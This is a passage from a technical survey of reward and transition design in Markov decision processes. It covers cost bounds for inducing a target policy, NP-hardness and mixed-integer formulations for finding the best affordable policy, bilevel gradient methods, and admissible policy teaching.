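For finite problems with a reward for every action in every state, the question is how much the designer must change. Ma and colleagues base their answer on the state where the target does worst under the original rewards. Let $Q^0$ be the Q values of an agent that acts optimally under those rewards. The target's worst shortfall, including the required Q-value margin, is

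$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \max_{s}\Bigl[\max_{a \ne \pi^{\dagger}(s)} Q^0(s,a) - Q^0(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) + \varepsilon\Bigr]_+.$$

The plus sign means that a negative number counts as zero, so a target that already leads by ε everywhere has no shortfall. Let $T$ be the number of recorded rewards and $n_{\min}$ the smallest number of records for any one action in any one state. The minimum cost then satisfies

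$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}^{1/p} \;\le\; \|r^{*}-r^{0}\|_p \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\,T^{1/p}.$$

Here $r^0$ is the original list of rewards and $r^{*}$ is the lowest-cost altered list. The cost is the sum of the changes when $p=1$, their Euclidean norm when $p=2$, and the largest change when $p=\infty$. When $p=\infty$, both $n_{\min}^{1/p}$ and $T^{1/p}$ equal 1. Both limits on the cost are proportional to the shortfall, so a designer can compare the likely costs of several targets after solving the original problem once.

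In the two-state example, moving has a Q value 1 lower than staying, and the required margin adds another 1, so Δ is 2. There are four recorded rewards, one for each action in each state.

| Cost measure | Lower limit | True minimum | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | 0.1 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.1 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Largest change | 0.1 | 1 | 1.9 |

To get the upper limit, Ma and colleagues raise the Q value of the target's action by Δ/2 in every state and lower every other Q value by Δ/2. This closes the largest gap and all smaller ones. They then compute the rewards from the new Q values. A reward equals its action's Q value minus γ times the expected value of the next state. The first term changes by Δ/2 and the second by at most γΔ/2, so no reward changes by more than (1 + γ)Δ/2. Applying this bound to all $T$ records gives the upper limit.

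In the two-state example, this change has the minimum cost. The Q value rises from 9 to 10 for moving and falls from 10 to 9 for staying. The value of each state is still 10, so the second term does not change, and each reward shifts by 1. The limit of 3.8 is too high only because it allows each reward to shift by 1.9.

The lower limit comes from the state with the largest shortfall. There, the Q value of the target policy's action must rise by Δ relative to that of the best alternative, so at least one of the two values must change by at least Δ/2. If no reward changes by more than $d$, no Q value can change by more than $d + \gamma d + \gamma^2 d + \dots = d/(1-\gamma)$. At least one reward estimate must therefore change by at least (1 − γ)Δ/2. The agent estimates a reward by averaging its records, and the smallest change to the records that shifts their average by a given amount is an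 equal shift to each. There are at least $n_{\min}$ records, which gives the remaining factor.

Under this reasoning, small changes in later rewards could add up to a large change in one Q value. In the two-state world they can, but they barely affect the agent's choice, because an agent that stays now can still move one step later. For example, raising every reward by 0.1 adds 1 to the Q values of both staying and moving. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true Euclidean cost is still 2, but the lower limit drops from 0.1 to 0.01.

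The lower limit can be exact when a choice is irreversible. Suppose an agent's only decision is which of two rooms to enter, and it then stays there forever. Raising every reward connected with one room by $d$ and lowering every reward connected with the other by $d$ changes the gap between the two Q values by $2d/(1-\gamma)$. To change the gap by $\Delta$, the designer therefore needs to change no reward by more than $(1-\gamma)\Delta/2$, which equals the lower limit. No better general lower limit is possible for that cost measure unless it uses more information about the transitions.

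The lower limit depends on only one action in one state, so it is the same whether the target falls short in one state or in a hundred. The upper limit counts every record, including those in states where the target is already best. The ratio of the upper limit to the lower is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), multiplied by a factor for the amount of data unless the designer counts only the largest change. Without that data factor, the ratio is 19 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 199 when it is 0.99.

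### The cheapest set of fines

Rakhsha and colleagues replace the single worst shortfall with a separate figure for each action in each state. For every non-target action, the gap compares the target with the neighbour policy $\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\}$, using scores $\rho$ and occupancies $\mu$ under the original rewards:

$$\chi_{\varepsilon}(s,a) = \left[\frac{\rho(\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\}) - \rho(\pi^{\dagger}) + \varepsilon}{\mu^{\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\}}(s)}\right]_+,$$

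and for the target's own actions it is zero. The numerator is the amount by which the neighbour's score must fall to give the target a score margin of ε. The denominator is the share of steps on which the neighbour is in $s$ and so takes the disputed action.

The gap is also the fine that a designer needs when making only non-target-only changes. A fine of $x$ on action $a$ in state $s$ leaves the target's score alone and lowers the neighbour's by $x$ times its occupancy of $s$. Requiring the neighbour to finish at least ε below the target gives

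$$\rho(\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\}) - \mu^{\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\}}(s)\,x \le \rho(\pi^{\dagger}) - \varepsilon.$$

The smallest $x$ that satisfies this and is not negative is the gap, so the cheapest non-target-only change is

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \chi_{\varepsilon}(s,a).$$

Each inequality involves only one adjustable reward, which is why the answer is the same for every norm.

In the two-state example with a coin-flip start, the target scores 0 under the original rewards, and the neighbour that stays in A scores 0.95, which is also its occupancy of A. For a score margin of 0.95, the gap is (0.95 − 0 + 0.95)/0.95 = 2, so the designer lowers the reward for staying in A by 2. For a score margin of 0.1, lowering it by about 1.11 is enough.

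Since these fines always work, they prove that any deterministic target is feasible under Rakhsha and colleagues' assumptions, and their cost is an upper limit on the minimum. For an agent that maximises long-run average reward, the full result is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\chi_{\varepsilon}\|_{\infty} \;\le\; \|R^{*}-R\|_p \;\le\; \|\chi_{\varepsilon}\|_p.$$

The double bars with the infinity sign denote the largest gap. α measures how much the consequences of different choices overlap. The overlap between two state–action pairs is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of their two probabilities of reaching that state. α is the smallest overlap between any two pairs. It is 1 if the next state never depends on the current state or action, and 0 if some two state–action pairs never lead to the same next state.

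Without discounting, a reward far in the future counts as much as one now, so the proof of the lower limit uses the overlap instead of γ. Any two choices share at least α of their next-state probability, so the effect of a reward change on the differences between Q values is multiplied by at most 1 − α with each further step. If no reward changes by more than $d$, the differences can change by at most $2d$ at first, then by $2d(1-\alpha)$, and so on, for a total of at most $2d/\alpha$. This total must be at least as large as the largest gap the target must overcome.

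In Rakhsha and colleagues' chain of states, two moves with different destinations share only their one-in-ten chance of a random landing, so α is 0.1. The largest reward change needed is therefore between one twentieth of the largest gap and the full gap. In a world with no randomness, α is usually 0, so the lower limit gives no information.

For reward changes alone, the proof in Rakhsha and colleagues' later article leads to a lower limit on the cost equal to (1 − γ + γα)/2 times the largest gap, where γ is the discount factor and α is the overlap. Heavier discounting (a smaller γ) and greater overlap can both raise this limit. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.0545, compared with 0.005 when the overlap is ignored.

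The upper limit is too high whenever raising the target's own rewards would help, as it does under the Euclidean norm in the two-state example. But it can be much lower than a limit that counts a change to every recorded reward, because the fines apply only where the target falls short. When the cost is the sum of the changes, the fines cost 4, which is the minimum, whereas Ma and colleagues' upper limit is 7.6.

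### Changing where actions lead

A designer who cannot alter rewards may be able to alter transitions. The resulting optimization problem is not convex, and it may have no solution. A policy's score is a weighted average of the rewards it collects, so if all the rewards are equal, every policy has the same score under any transitions. If the rewards differ by no more than ε, the designer cannot create a score margin of ε.

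Rakhsha and colleagues give a condition under which a solution does exist. Their designer takes each action that competes too well with the target and redirects it towards the state with the lowest value. To keep every state reachable, the designer must leave at least a small fraction δ of each original transition probability in place. Let $V$ be the target's state values, $V_{\min}$ the lowest of them, $\mathrm{sp}(V)$ the difference between the highest and the lowest, and $B(s)$ the expected value of the next state when the agent takes the target's action in $s$. After the redirection, the target's action leads by at least

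$$\beta(s,a) = \bigl[R(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) + B(s)\bigr] - \bigl[R(s,a) + V_{\min}\bigr] - \delta\,\mathrm{sp}(V).$$

A solution exists if, for every action that needs redirecting, β is at least ε(1 + D), where $D$ is the longest expected travel time between any two states under the target policy. The threshold increases with $D$ because an agent that has been sent far away takes a long time to return to $s$. The neighbour policy then visits $s$ rarely, so the same score margin requires a larger lead in Q value.

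Full redirection is usually more than the designer needs. If a rival action currently leads by $\chi_0$, the gap without any margin, it is enough to redirect it by the fraction

$$\lambda = \frac{\chi_0(s,a) + \varepsilon(1+D)}{\chi_0(s,a) + \beta(s,a)}.$$

The cost for that action is at most 2λ, because moving probability raises one entry and lowers others by the same total.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It assumes the target's own transitions stay fixed, and a designer who improved them might succeed where redirection fails. Rakhsha and colleagues' lower limit for transition changes is much weaker than the one for rewards. The size of the change, multiplied by the largest absolute state value, must be at least δα/2 times the largest gap. With the δ of 0.0001 used in their experiments and an overlap α of 0.1, δα/2 is 0.000005.

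### Rewards, transitions or both

Rakhsha and colleagues compared the two kinds of change on the four-state version of their chain. Two states have a reward of 0.5 and one has −0.5, whichever way the agent moves. They varied the reward of the remaining state between −5 and 5 and the required score margin between 0 and 1. The agent maximises average reward, and the designer measures the largest change.

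Reward changes succeeded at every score margin, although the cost rose as the margin grew. Transition changes became infeasible above a margin of 0.85, or 0.75 in the later article, where the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99. The true thresholds may be higher, because the heuristic solver for transition changes could miss a solution that exists.

Rabinovich and colleagues' circular route is the opposite case, where transition changes succeed and payments tied to states fail. Reward changes could also induce this route if the designer could set a reward for each action, as in Rakhsha and colleagues' setting.

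Rabinovich and colleagues also tried a four-by-four grid, where the teacher wanted the agent to follow the edges instead of taking the shortest path through the centre. The agent adopted the new route after four rounds of planning, the same number it needed to find the shortest path unaided. They measured the teacher's effort by how much the agent's behaviour and transitions differed from those of an agent following the target route in the unaltered grid. The effort was 7.17 units for diverting the agent and 2.15 for helping it find the shortest path sooner.

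A designer who can alter both rewards and transitions always has a solution, because reward changes alone are enough. The minimum cost of a joint change is never higher than that of changing only rewards or only transitions. Rakhsha and colleagues found that joint changes could cost much less than either, both on the chain and in a nine-state navigation problem. The true minimum may be lower still, since their joint solver is approximate.

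Combining reward changes with redirected actions reduces the cost because each kind of change can be used where it is most effective. Lowering an action's reward by 1 always lowers its Q value by 1. Redirecting the action lowers its Q value in proportion to the difference in value between the state it used to reach and the state it reaches now. Rakhsha and colleagues build a joint solution by first redirecting actions away from the most valuable states, then lowering rewards once further redirection would cost more for the same effect.

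The difference in state values at which redirecting transitions becomes cheaper than changing rewards depends on the relative cost of the two changes. In the experiments, a unit of reward change costs three times as much as a unit of transition change. With a discount factor of 0.99, redirection is then cheaper whenever the two states differ in value by more than about 0.67. If transitions cost more to change, the designer would change them less and the joint program would save less.

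## What if the designer wants the best affordable policy, not a named one?

A designer often has a goal but no specific policy in mind. Zhang and Parkes simulated a child who walks home from school across a small grid, enjoys the park and dislikes the road. The parents want the child home, preferably without a stop at the park, and can offer only limited treats. Zhang and Parkes set the limit so that the treats could persuade the child to visit the park and then walk home, but rarely to walk straight home.

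Zhang and Parkes call the search for the best affordable policy value-based policy teaching. The designer has its own reward function, $G$, and looks for the payments $\Delta$ and the policy $\pi$ that solve

$$\begin{aligned} \max_{\Delta,\,\pi}\quad & V_G^{\pi}(\text{start}) \\ \text{subject to}\quad & \pi \text{ is optimal for the agent under } R+\Delta, \\ & \Delta(s)\ge 0 \ \text{ for every state } s, \qquad V_{\Delta}^{\pi}(\text{start}) \le D_{\max}. \end{aligned}$$

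Here $V_G^{\pi}$ is the designer's expected discounted reward under the policy the agent ends up following, and the last line limits payments in the same way as for a named target. In this form, the designer gains nothing by spending less than the limit. A designer who wants to save money can subtract the payments from $G$, and the problem stays NP-hard as long as there is also a spending limit. Zhang and Parkes left open how hard the problem is without a spending limit.

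### Why the convex program no longer works

When the target policy is named, every constraint is linear in the payments. Here the policy is also unknown, and it affects the designer's value, the amount spent and the conditions for the agent to choose it. The designer could solve a linear program for each policy and keep the best result, but the child has five actions (four directions and staying put), so a grid with 20 states has 5²⁰ policies, or about 95 trillion.

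The designer cannot rely on improving a scheme in small steps either. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that makes a single decision. The agent earns 1 for going right and nothing for going left, while the designer earns 1 only if the agent goes left. A bonus of 1 for going left makes the agent indifferent, and Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent does what the designer prefers. Any smaller bonus, even 0.99, leaves the designer with nothing, so the designer cannot tell from small trial increases that a larger one would work.

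### A knapsack problem in disguise

The knapsack problem is to choose items with the highest total value whose total weight stays within a given capacity. It is NP-hard, and Zhang and Parkes proved that their problem is too by showing how to rewrite any knapsack problem as a policy-teaching problem. The agent considers the items in order and takes or leaves each one. Taking an item lowers the agent's reward by the item's weight and gives the designer the item's value. The designer's spending limit corresponds to the knapsack's capacity.

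Suppose there are three items, the discount factor is 0.9 and the spending limit is 10.

| Item | Weight | Value | Agent's reward for taking it | Designer's reward if the agent takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | −6.67 | 11.11 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | −6.17 | 9.88 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | −6.86 | 9.60 |

The rewards in the last two columns are the weights and values divided by 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. This cancels the discounting, so taking the items lowers the agent's return, measured from the start, by exactly 6, 5 and 5. Without payments, the agent takes no items. A payment of 6.67 for taking item 1 offsets the agent's loss and uses 6 of the spending limit. Because no decision affects the later ones, the designer can get the agent to take any set of items by spending their total weight.

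Item 1 has the most value per unit of weight, but it leaves room for only 4 more, too little for either of the others. Items 2 and 3 together weigh exactly 10 and are worth 15. A designer who started with the most cost-effective behaviour would therefore get a value of 10, a third less than the best possible result. With three items, the designer can check all eight combinations, but with 50 there are about 10¹⁵. A method that solved every policy-teaching problem quickly would also solve every knapsack problem quickly.

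The answer also depends on how the agent breaks ties. If it needs even slightly more than its loss to take an item, items 2 and 3 cost more than 10, and the designer's best result falls from 15 to 10.

The problem is hard because each choice is all-or-nothing. Suppose the agent took item 1 every time and item 2 with probability 0.8. The expected payments would be 6 + 4 = 10, and the designer's expected value would be 10 + 6.4 = 16.4. If payments are tied to actions and the designer counts their expected total, a linear program can find the best randomized policy, because the smallest expected total for any policy equals what the agent gives up by following it. But an agent that is indifferent about item 2 has no reason to take it exactly 80 per cent of the time.

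### The mixed integer program

For agents that don't randomise, Zhang and Parkes wrote the problem as a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variable $X_{sa}$ is 1 if the induced policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. Exactly one of these variables equals 1 in each state, so together they spell out a policy. Two inequalities connect them to the agent's state values $V$ and Q values $Q$:

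$$V(s) \ge Q(s,a), \qquad V(s) \le Q(s,a) + M(1-X_{sa}) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

$M$ is a constant larger than any possible gap between $V(s)$ and $Q(s,a)$. If $X_{sa}$ is 0, the second inequality holds automatically. If $X_{sa}$ is 1, the $M$ term disappears and the two inequalities force $V(s)$ to equal $Q(s,a)$. Since $V(s)$ is at least as large as every other Q value in that state, the chosen action must be one of the agent's best.

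The program needs similar constraints to calculate the designer's value and the expected payments. The designer's value for a state is normally written as $\sum_a Q_G(s,a)X_{sa}$, but this multiplies unknowns, which a linear program does not allow. Zhang and Parkes therefore used a pair of big-M inequalities that make $V_G(s)$ equal $Q_G(s,a)$ for the chosen action and do not constrain it for the other actions. They also included an optional constraint that adds a Q-value margin.

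$M$ should be as small as the problem allows. If the rewards lie between −1 and 2, payments are at most 2 and the discount factor is 0.7, the agent's values lie between about −3.3 and 13.3, so an $M$ of 16.7 is enough. Solvers usually begin by letting the whole-number variables take fractional values, then rule out groups of policies whose best possible result is too low. With $M$ at 1,000, an $X_{sa}$ of 0.999 would let $V(s)$ exceed $Q(s,a)$ by 1. The solver could then rule out very few groups and would have to examine many more policies.

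In 2008, solving problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds on a 2.4 GHz desktop computer. Problems with 20 states and 5 actions took 4 to 7 minutes. Zhang and Parkes judged that solution time grows exponentially with the number of states. Better hardware and solvers will have made larger problems feasible since then, but with five actions, each extra state still multiplies the number of policies by five.

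### Two classes with near-optimal solutions

Ben-Porat and colleagues looked for kinds of MDP in which a designer can quickly get close to the best result. Their designer offers bonuses for actions, and the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, $H$, without discounting. The budget limits the sum of all the bonuses, including those the agent never collects. A bonus in a state that the agent reaches one time in a hundred counts in full, whereas Zhang and Parkes would count a hundredth of it (before discounting).

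The first class is stochastic trees, in which chance can affect where an action leads but only one state leads to each later state. Ben-Porat and colleagues found that the agent earns the same total under the smallest total bonuses that make it adopt a policy as it would have earned without bonuses. The earlier two-state example shows the same effect. Without a margin, a bonus of 1 for every move is enough, and the agent's total is 10, the same as it earned by always staying.

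As a result, the bonus needed to change the agent's action in one state does not depend on the bonuses further down the tree. It equals the original Q value of the agent's usual action minus that of the desired action. The STAR algorithm works back from the ends of the tree. For each state and each possible budget, it records the highest value the designer can get from that point on. At each state, it considers every action, sets aside the bonus that action needs, and splits the rest of the budget among the states that may follow.

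STAR rounds budgets to fixed units, so it needs a slightly larger budget, $B(1+\alpha)$, to do at least as well for the designer as the best scheme for $B$. The running time grows with the cube of $1/\alpha$, so halving the extra budget makes STAR take about eight times as long.

The second class is deterministic processes, in which each action always leads to the same next state. Each policy then produces a single path, and the designer can afford a path if the agent's original total reward on it is within $B$ of the agent's best total. In one example, the agent's favourite path earns the agent 8 and the designer 2. A second path earns the agent 7 and the designer 3.5, and the designer's favourite earns the agent 6 and the designer 5. A budget of 1 is enough for the second path, and a budget of 2 is enough for the designer's favourite.

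Longer problems have too many paths to list. For these, the DFAR algorithm rounds rewards to multiples of a small number ε and keeps only the pairs of designer and agent totals that no other pair beats on both. If the rewards are already multiples of ε, the result is optimal. Otherwise, with a budget of $B + H\varepsilon$, the designer's value is at most $H\varepsilon$ below the best possible for $B$. In tests on 10,000 random problems with five steps and ten actions per step, the results stayed between this guarantee and the optimum, which Ben-Porat and colleagues found by checking every path.

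Both classes are still NP-hard to solve exactly, and more general MDPs remain for future work. The guarantees also assume that the agent breaks ties in the designer's favor, although a small extra bonus can usually ensure this.

### Following the slope of a smoothed agent

Larger problems need a different approach, and most recent work changes the model of the agent. An entropy-regularised agent receives its usual rewards plus τ times its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices over the available actions. With $x$ standing for the numbers the designer can adjust, its best policy is

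$$\pi_x(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\bigl(Q_x(s,a)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_b \exp\bigl(Q_x(s,b)/\tau\bigr)},$$

where the Q values include the future entropy bonuses. The agent takes better actions more often, and as τ shrinks it comes closer to always taking the best one. For any τ above zero there is exactly one best policy, and it changes smoothly with the rewards. The sudden jump in the one-decision example becomes a slope that the designer can follow.

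Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, derived the slope for a designer facing one or more agents whose preferences or circumstances vary at random. For one agent with fixed transitions, it is

$$\frac{dJ}{dx} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\partial A_x(s_t,a_t)}{\partial x}\,\bar Q(s_t,a_t) + \frac{\partial \bar r_x(s_t,a_t)}{\partial x}\right)\right].$$

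$J$ is the designer's expected total reward, $\bar r_x$ is the designer's reward at each step after the cost of incentives, and $\bar Q$ is the designer's Q values. $A_x$ is the agent's advantage, which is an action's Q value minus the average Q value of the agent's choices in that state. The first term is how much a change in $x$ makes the agent favour an action, times what that action is worth to the designer. The second term is the direct effect on the designer's own reward, such as the cost of a larger bonus. Researchers call the whole expression a hypergradient because it takes the agent's response into account.

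The designer doesn't need to know how the agent learns. Thoma and colleagues estimate the hypergradient from observed behaviour, provided the agent's policy is close to its best one. They prove that their method converges to a stationary point, where no small change in $x$ gives a first-order improvement.

### What smoothing costs

A stationary point may be far from the best solution. Suppose the one-decision agent again gives up 1 by going left, and the designer gains 2 when the agent goes left. The designer subtracts the bonus $x$ from its own total whether or not the agent collects it. If the agent maximises reward and breaks ties in the designer's favour, the best bonus is 1, which leaves the designer with 2 − 1 = 1.

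With τ at 0.1 and a bonus of $x$, the agent goes left with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{(1-x)/0.1})$. The designer's total is $2p - x$, and its slope is $2p(1-p)/0.1 - 1$. At a bonus of 0, the slope is about −1 because the agent almost never goes left and a slightly larger bonus barely changes that. A designer who follows the slope uphill from any bonus below about 0.71 ends up offering nothing. From any higher start, the designer reaches a bonus of about 1.29 and a total of about 0.61.

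The smoothing also introduces a bias. The designer offers a bonus of 1.29, although 1 would be enough for an agent that always maximises reward. With τ at 0.5, the slope is never positive, so the best bonus is 0, even though 1 would still be enough for that agent.

Thoma and colleagues found a similar trap in a simulation with four connected rooms. The agent walks to one of two goals, and the designer uses small fines to steer it through a marked cell. The shortest route to one goal already passes through the room with that cell, but the designer has to block a corridor completely to divert an agent heading for the other goal. Smaller fines add to the designer's cost and change little. In one setting, their method scored 0.91, while a method with exact gradients scored 0.58 and one that only compared outcomes scored 0.59. They attribute the difference to noise in their method's estimates,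 which they say let the search escape the trap. However, they chose that setting to show the effect, and the three methods did about equally well in most of the nine settings.

Gradually reducing τ can remove the bias. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues proved in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that their method then reaches a stationary point of the original problem, but convergence is slow. To halve the remaining squared slope, the designer needs about 1,000 times as many samples, compared with 8 times as many when τ stays fixed. The proof also assumes that the agent's best response stays smooth at τ = 0, which excludes jumps like the one in the one-decision example. As τ shrinks, the agent settles on the most random of its optimal policies, whereas Zhang and Parkes's program lets the designer pick the optimal policy it prefers.

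Entropy regularisation does not always ensure that the agent finds its best response. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with one state, two actions and a restricted set of policies. An agent that improves its policy in small steps can get stuck taking the better action about 42 per cent of the time, although 75 per cent is possible. This happens at every level of regularisation. In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) have the designer optimise against whatever policy a given learning algorithm returns, so they do not need to assume a unique best response.

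### Penalties, and side payments to several agents

Another group of methods keeps the agent's policy as a variable and penalises any shortfall from the agent's best possible value. The designer maximises

$$f(x,\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';x) - V(\pi;x)\bigr],$$

where $f$ is the designer's objective, $V$ is the agent's value and λ sets the size of the penalty. In *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) worked out how large λ must be. If $f$ always lies between −10 and 10, a λ of 200 ensures that at the best solution of the penalised problem the agent falls short by at most 0.1. The designer can improve $x$ and π together without working out how the best response changes with $x$. But the penalised problem is usually not convex, so a search can still stop at a poor solution.

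*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) uses a related method for a designer who makes side payments to several agents. Each agent solves its own MDP and is unaffected by the others, but the designer's reward depends on the states of all the agents. If an agent has several optimal policies, it follows the one that is best for the designer.

In a small example with two agents, the designer earns 5 if one of them goes to the other's goal and 6 if both do. Diverting the first costs 1 and diverting the second costs 2. The problem has four stationary points:

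| Payments to the two agents | Designer's reward | Designer's total after payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 and 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 3 |

The second row gives the best solution, but a method that guarantees only a stationary point could stop at any of the four.

Wei and colleagues' larger test has two robots on a six-by-six grid. The robots earn 10 at a main goal and 8 at either of two lesser goals, and lose 5 in cells with fire. The designer wants both robots to finish at the lesser goals and subtracts a tenth of the side payments from its own reward. Wei and colleagues ran the algorithm three times, each time starting with payments of 2 to each robot and changing only the initial policies.

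| Initial policies | Final payments | Designer's reward | Designer's total after payment costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot's best response to the payments | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| The policies that serve the designer best | 3.23 and 4.36 | 9.70 | 8.94 |
| Favourable to the designer for robot 1 only | 3.23 and 0.51 | 2.12 | 1.75 |

The way the algorithm adjusts payments probably explains the differences. It raises a payment when the policy under consideration visits the paid state more often than the robot's best response would. If the two policies are the same, only the cost of the payment matters, so the payment falls. Payments rose for the robots that started with policies the designer liked and fell for the others. A designer using this method should therefore start from the behaviour they want and try several starting points. Even the total of 8.94 may not be the highest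 possible.

Wei and colleagues proved that their algorithm approaches a stationary point, with an error that shrinks as it takes more, smaller steps. Their proof assumes that an agent's value has a steep slope whenever its policy is far from optimal. Zeng and colleagues point out that this condition generally fails for agents without an entropy bonus. For example, the slope can be nearly flat for an agent that almost never tries the better of two actions. The guarantee is therefore most reliable when every policy the algorithm considers gives each action a reasonable chance.

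## What if the designer only wants to rule out certain actions?

Some designers do not mind which policy the agent follows, as long as it avoids certain actions. A park manager might let a robot take any route that stays off the grass. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, studied this version of the problem. Their designer divides the actions in each state into permitted and forbidden ones. A policy is admissible if it takes only permitted actions in the states it visits, whatever it would do in states it never reaches. (Zhang and Parkes used "admissible" for payment schemes, which is a separate idea.)

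Ruling out actions would be easy if the size of the change did not matter. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a reward function that rules them out by assigning 0 to every permitted action and −1 to every forbidden one. But these rewards replace the original ones, so the change may be very large and the agent no longer has any reason to do its job. Banihashem and colleagues look for a small change that also leaves the agent performing well by the original rewards.

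### The objective

The agent plans with the altered rewards $R'$, while the original rewards $R$ still measure how well it does the real task. Banihashem and colleagues assume that the agent may settle for any deterministic policy whose score under $R'$ is less than ε below the best. Let $\mathrm{OPT}_{\varepsilon}(R')$ be the set of these near-optimal policies and $\Pi_{\text{adm}}$ the set of admissible ones. The designer's problem is

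$$\min_{R'}\;\max_{\pi\in\mathrm{OPT}_{\varepsilon}(R')}\;\|R'-R\|_2-\lambda\,\rho(\pi;R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{OPT}_{\varepsilon}(R')\subseteq\Pi_{\text{adm}}.$$

The constraint requires the agent's best policy to outscore every inadmissible policy by at least ε, so ε is again a score margin. The objective is the Euclidean size of the change minus λ times the agent's score under the original rewards. The weight λ determines how much extra reward change the designer would accept to raise that score by one unit. If λ is 1, the limit is one unit of change. Only the size of the change matters when λ is 0.

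The maximum over π makes the problem pessimistic. If the agent has several near-optimal policies, the designer plans for the one with the lowest original score. Zhang and Parkes, and Ben-Porat and colleagues, instead assume that an indifferent agent chooses the policy the designer prefers.

A solution exists whenever at least one policy is admissible, because the designer can induce that policy by giving enough reward for its actions in the states it visits and none for any other actions.

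The constraint does not require every admissible policy to be optimal, because for some sets of admissible policies that is impossible. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) discusses a world with two states and two actions, where the admissible policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. If both policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two inadmissible policies are optimal too. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some sets of admissible policies fit no reward function, and gave polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable one where it exists. These algorithms are fast partly because they do not have to stay close to any original rewards.

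### Why a looser goal is harder to compute

Accepting more policies cannot raise the minimum cost, since the designer could still pick one of them and induce it. But it makes the minimum harder to find. With a single target policy, the rewards must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Here, each inadmissible policy only has to do worse than some admissible policy, and the designer must work out which one that should be.

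Even with one state, the set of acceptable rewards may not be convex, in which case it cannot be searched with a single convex program. Suppose a forbidden action has reward 5, two permitted actions have rewards 4 and 1, and the best permitted action must beat the forbidden one by at least 1. Raising either permitted reward to 6 works. Halfway between these two solutions, the permitted actions have rewards 5 and 3.5, so the forbidden action ties for best. As in the search for the best policy within budget, there are usually far too many policies to solve a separate program for each.

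Banihashem and colleagues proved that no shortcut works in general. For any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems whose minimum cost is at most ξ from problems whose minimum cost is more than

$$\xi\,\sqrt{(|S|\,|A|)^{1-p}}.$$

This holds for any fixed positive margin and any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, even when λ is 0. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a cost within this factor of the minimum. When $p$ is close to 0, the factor is close to the square root of the number of state–action pairs, or about 100 for a problem with 2,500 states and four actions. The knapsack argument for the best affordable policy ruled out only an efficient exact method, but this theorem also rules out efficient methods that guarantee a good approximation. The theorem concerns the worst case, so particular problems may be much easier.

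The proof starts from an NP-complete problem called exact cover by 3-sets. Given $3k$ elements and a list of triples, the problem is to decide whether some $k$ of the triples together include every element exactly once. Banihashem and colleagues turn this into an MDP with a state for each element, a state for each triple and one extra "check state", which limits how much the designer changes the rewards. The agent lands at random in an element state or the check state.

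- In an element state, the agent can take a forbidden exit or move to the state of any triple that contains the element. The permitted moves fall just short of the required margin, and a bonus of 1 in the triple's state makes up the difference.
- In the check state, the forbidden action leads to a random triple state, so every bonus makes that action more tempting. The permitted action pays enough to keep the margin only while the bonuses add up to about $k$ or less.

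The designer therefore needs bonuses that serve every element without exceeding a total of $k$. With six elements, $k$ is 2. If the triples are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, bonuses of 1 for the first and last serve all six elements, at a Euclidean cost of √2. If the last triple is {5, 6, 1} instead, elements 2, 4 and 6 each appear in only one triple, so the designer needs three bonuses, and these make the forbidden action in the check state too attractive.

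When no exact cover exists, the designer has to change rewards in the element states or the check state. The MDP contains many copies of these states, all connected to the same triple states, and the designer must repeat the change in every copy. With enough copies, the cost exceeds √k by the factor in the theorem. An algorithm that could distinguish the low-cost problems from the high-cost ones could therefore determine whether an exact cover exists.

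The construction also shows that penalizing each forbidden action separately can change the rewards more than necessary. Penalties on all the forbidden exits would work, and the designer could calculate them without any search. But every copy of every element state would need them, when a few well-placed bonuses might be enough.

### Committing to one policy

Banihashem and colleagues replace the problem with a stricter one, which they call a surrogate. The designer chooses one admissible policy π along with the rewards, and every near-optimal policy must take the same actions as π in the states that π visits:

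$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{adm}},\,R'}\;\|R'-R\|_2-\lambda\,\rho(\pi;R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{OPT}_{\varepsilon}(R')\subseteq\{\pi' : \pi'(s)=\pi(s)\text{ if }\mu^{\pi}(s)>0\}.$$

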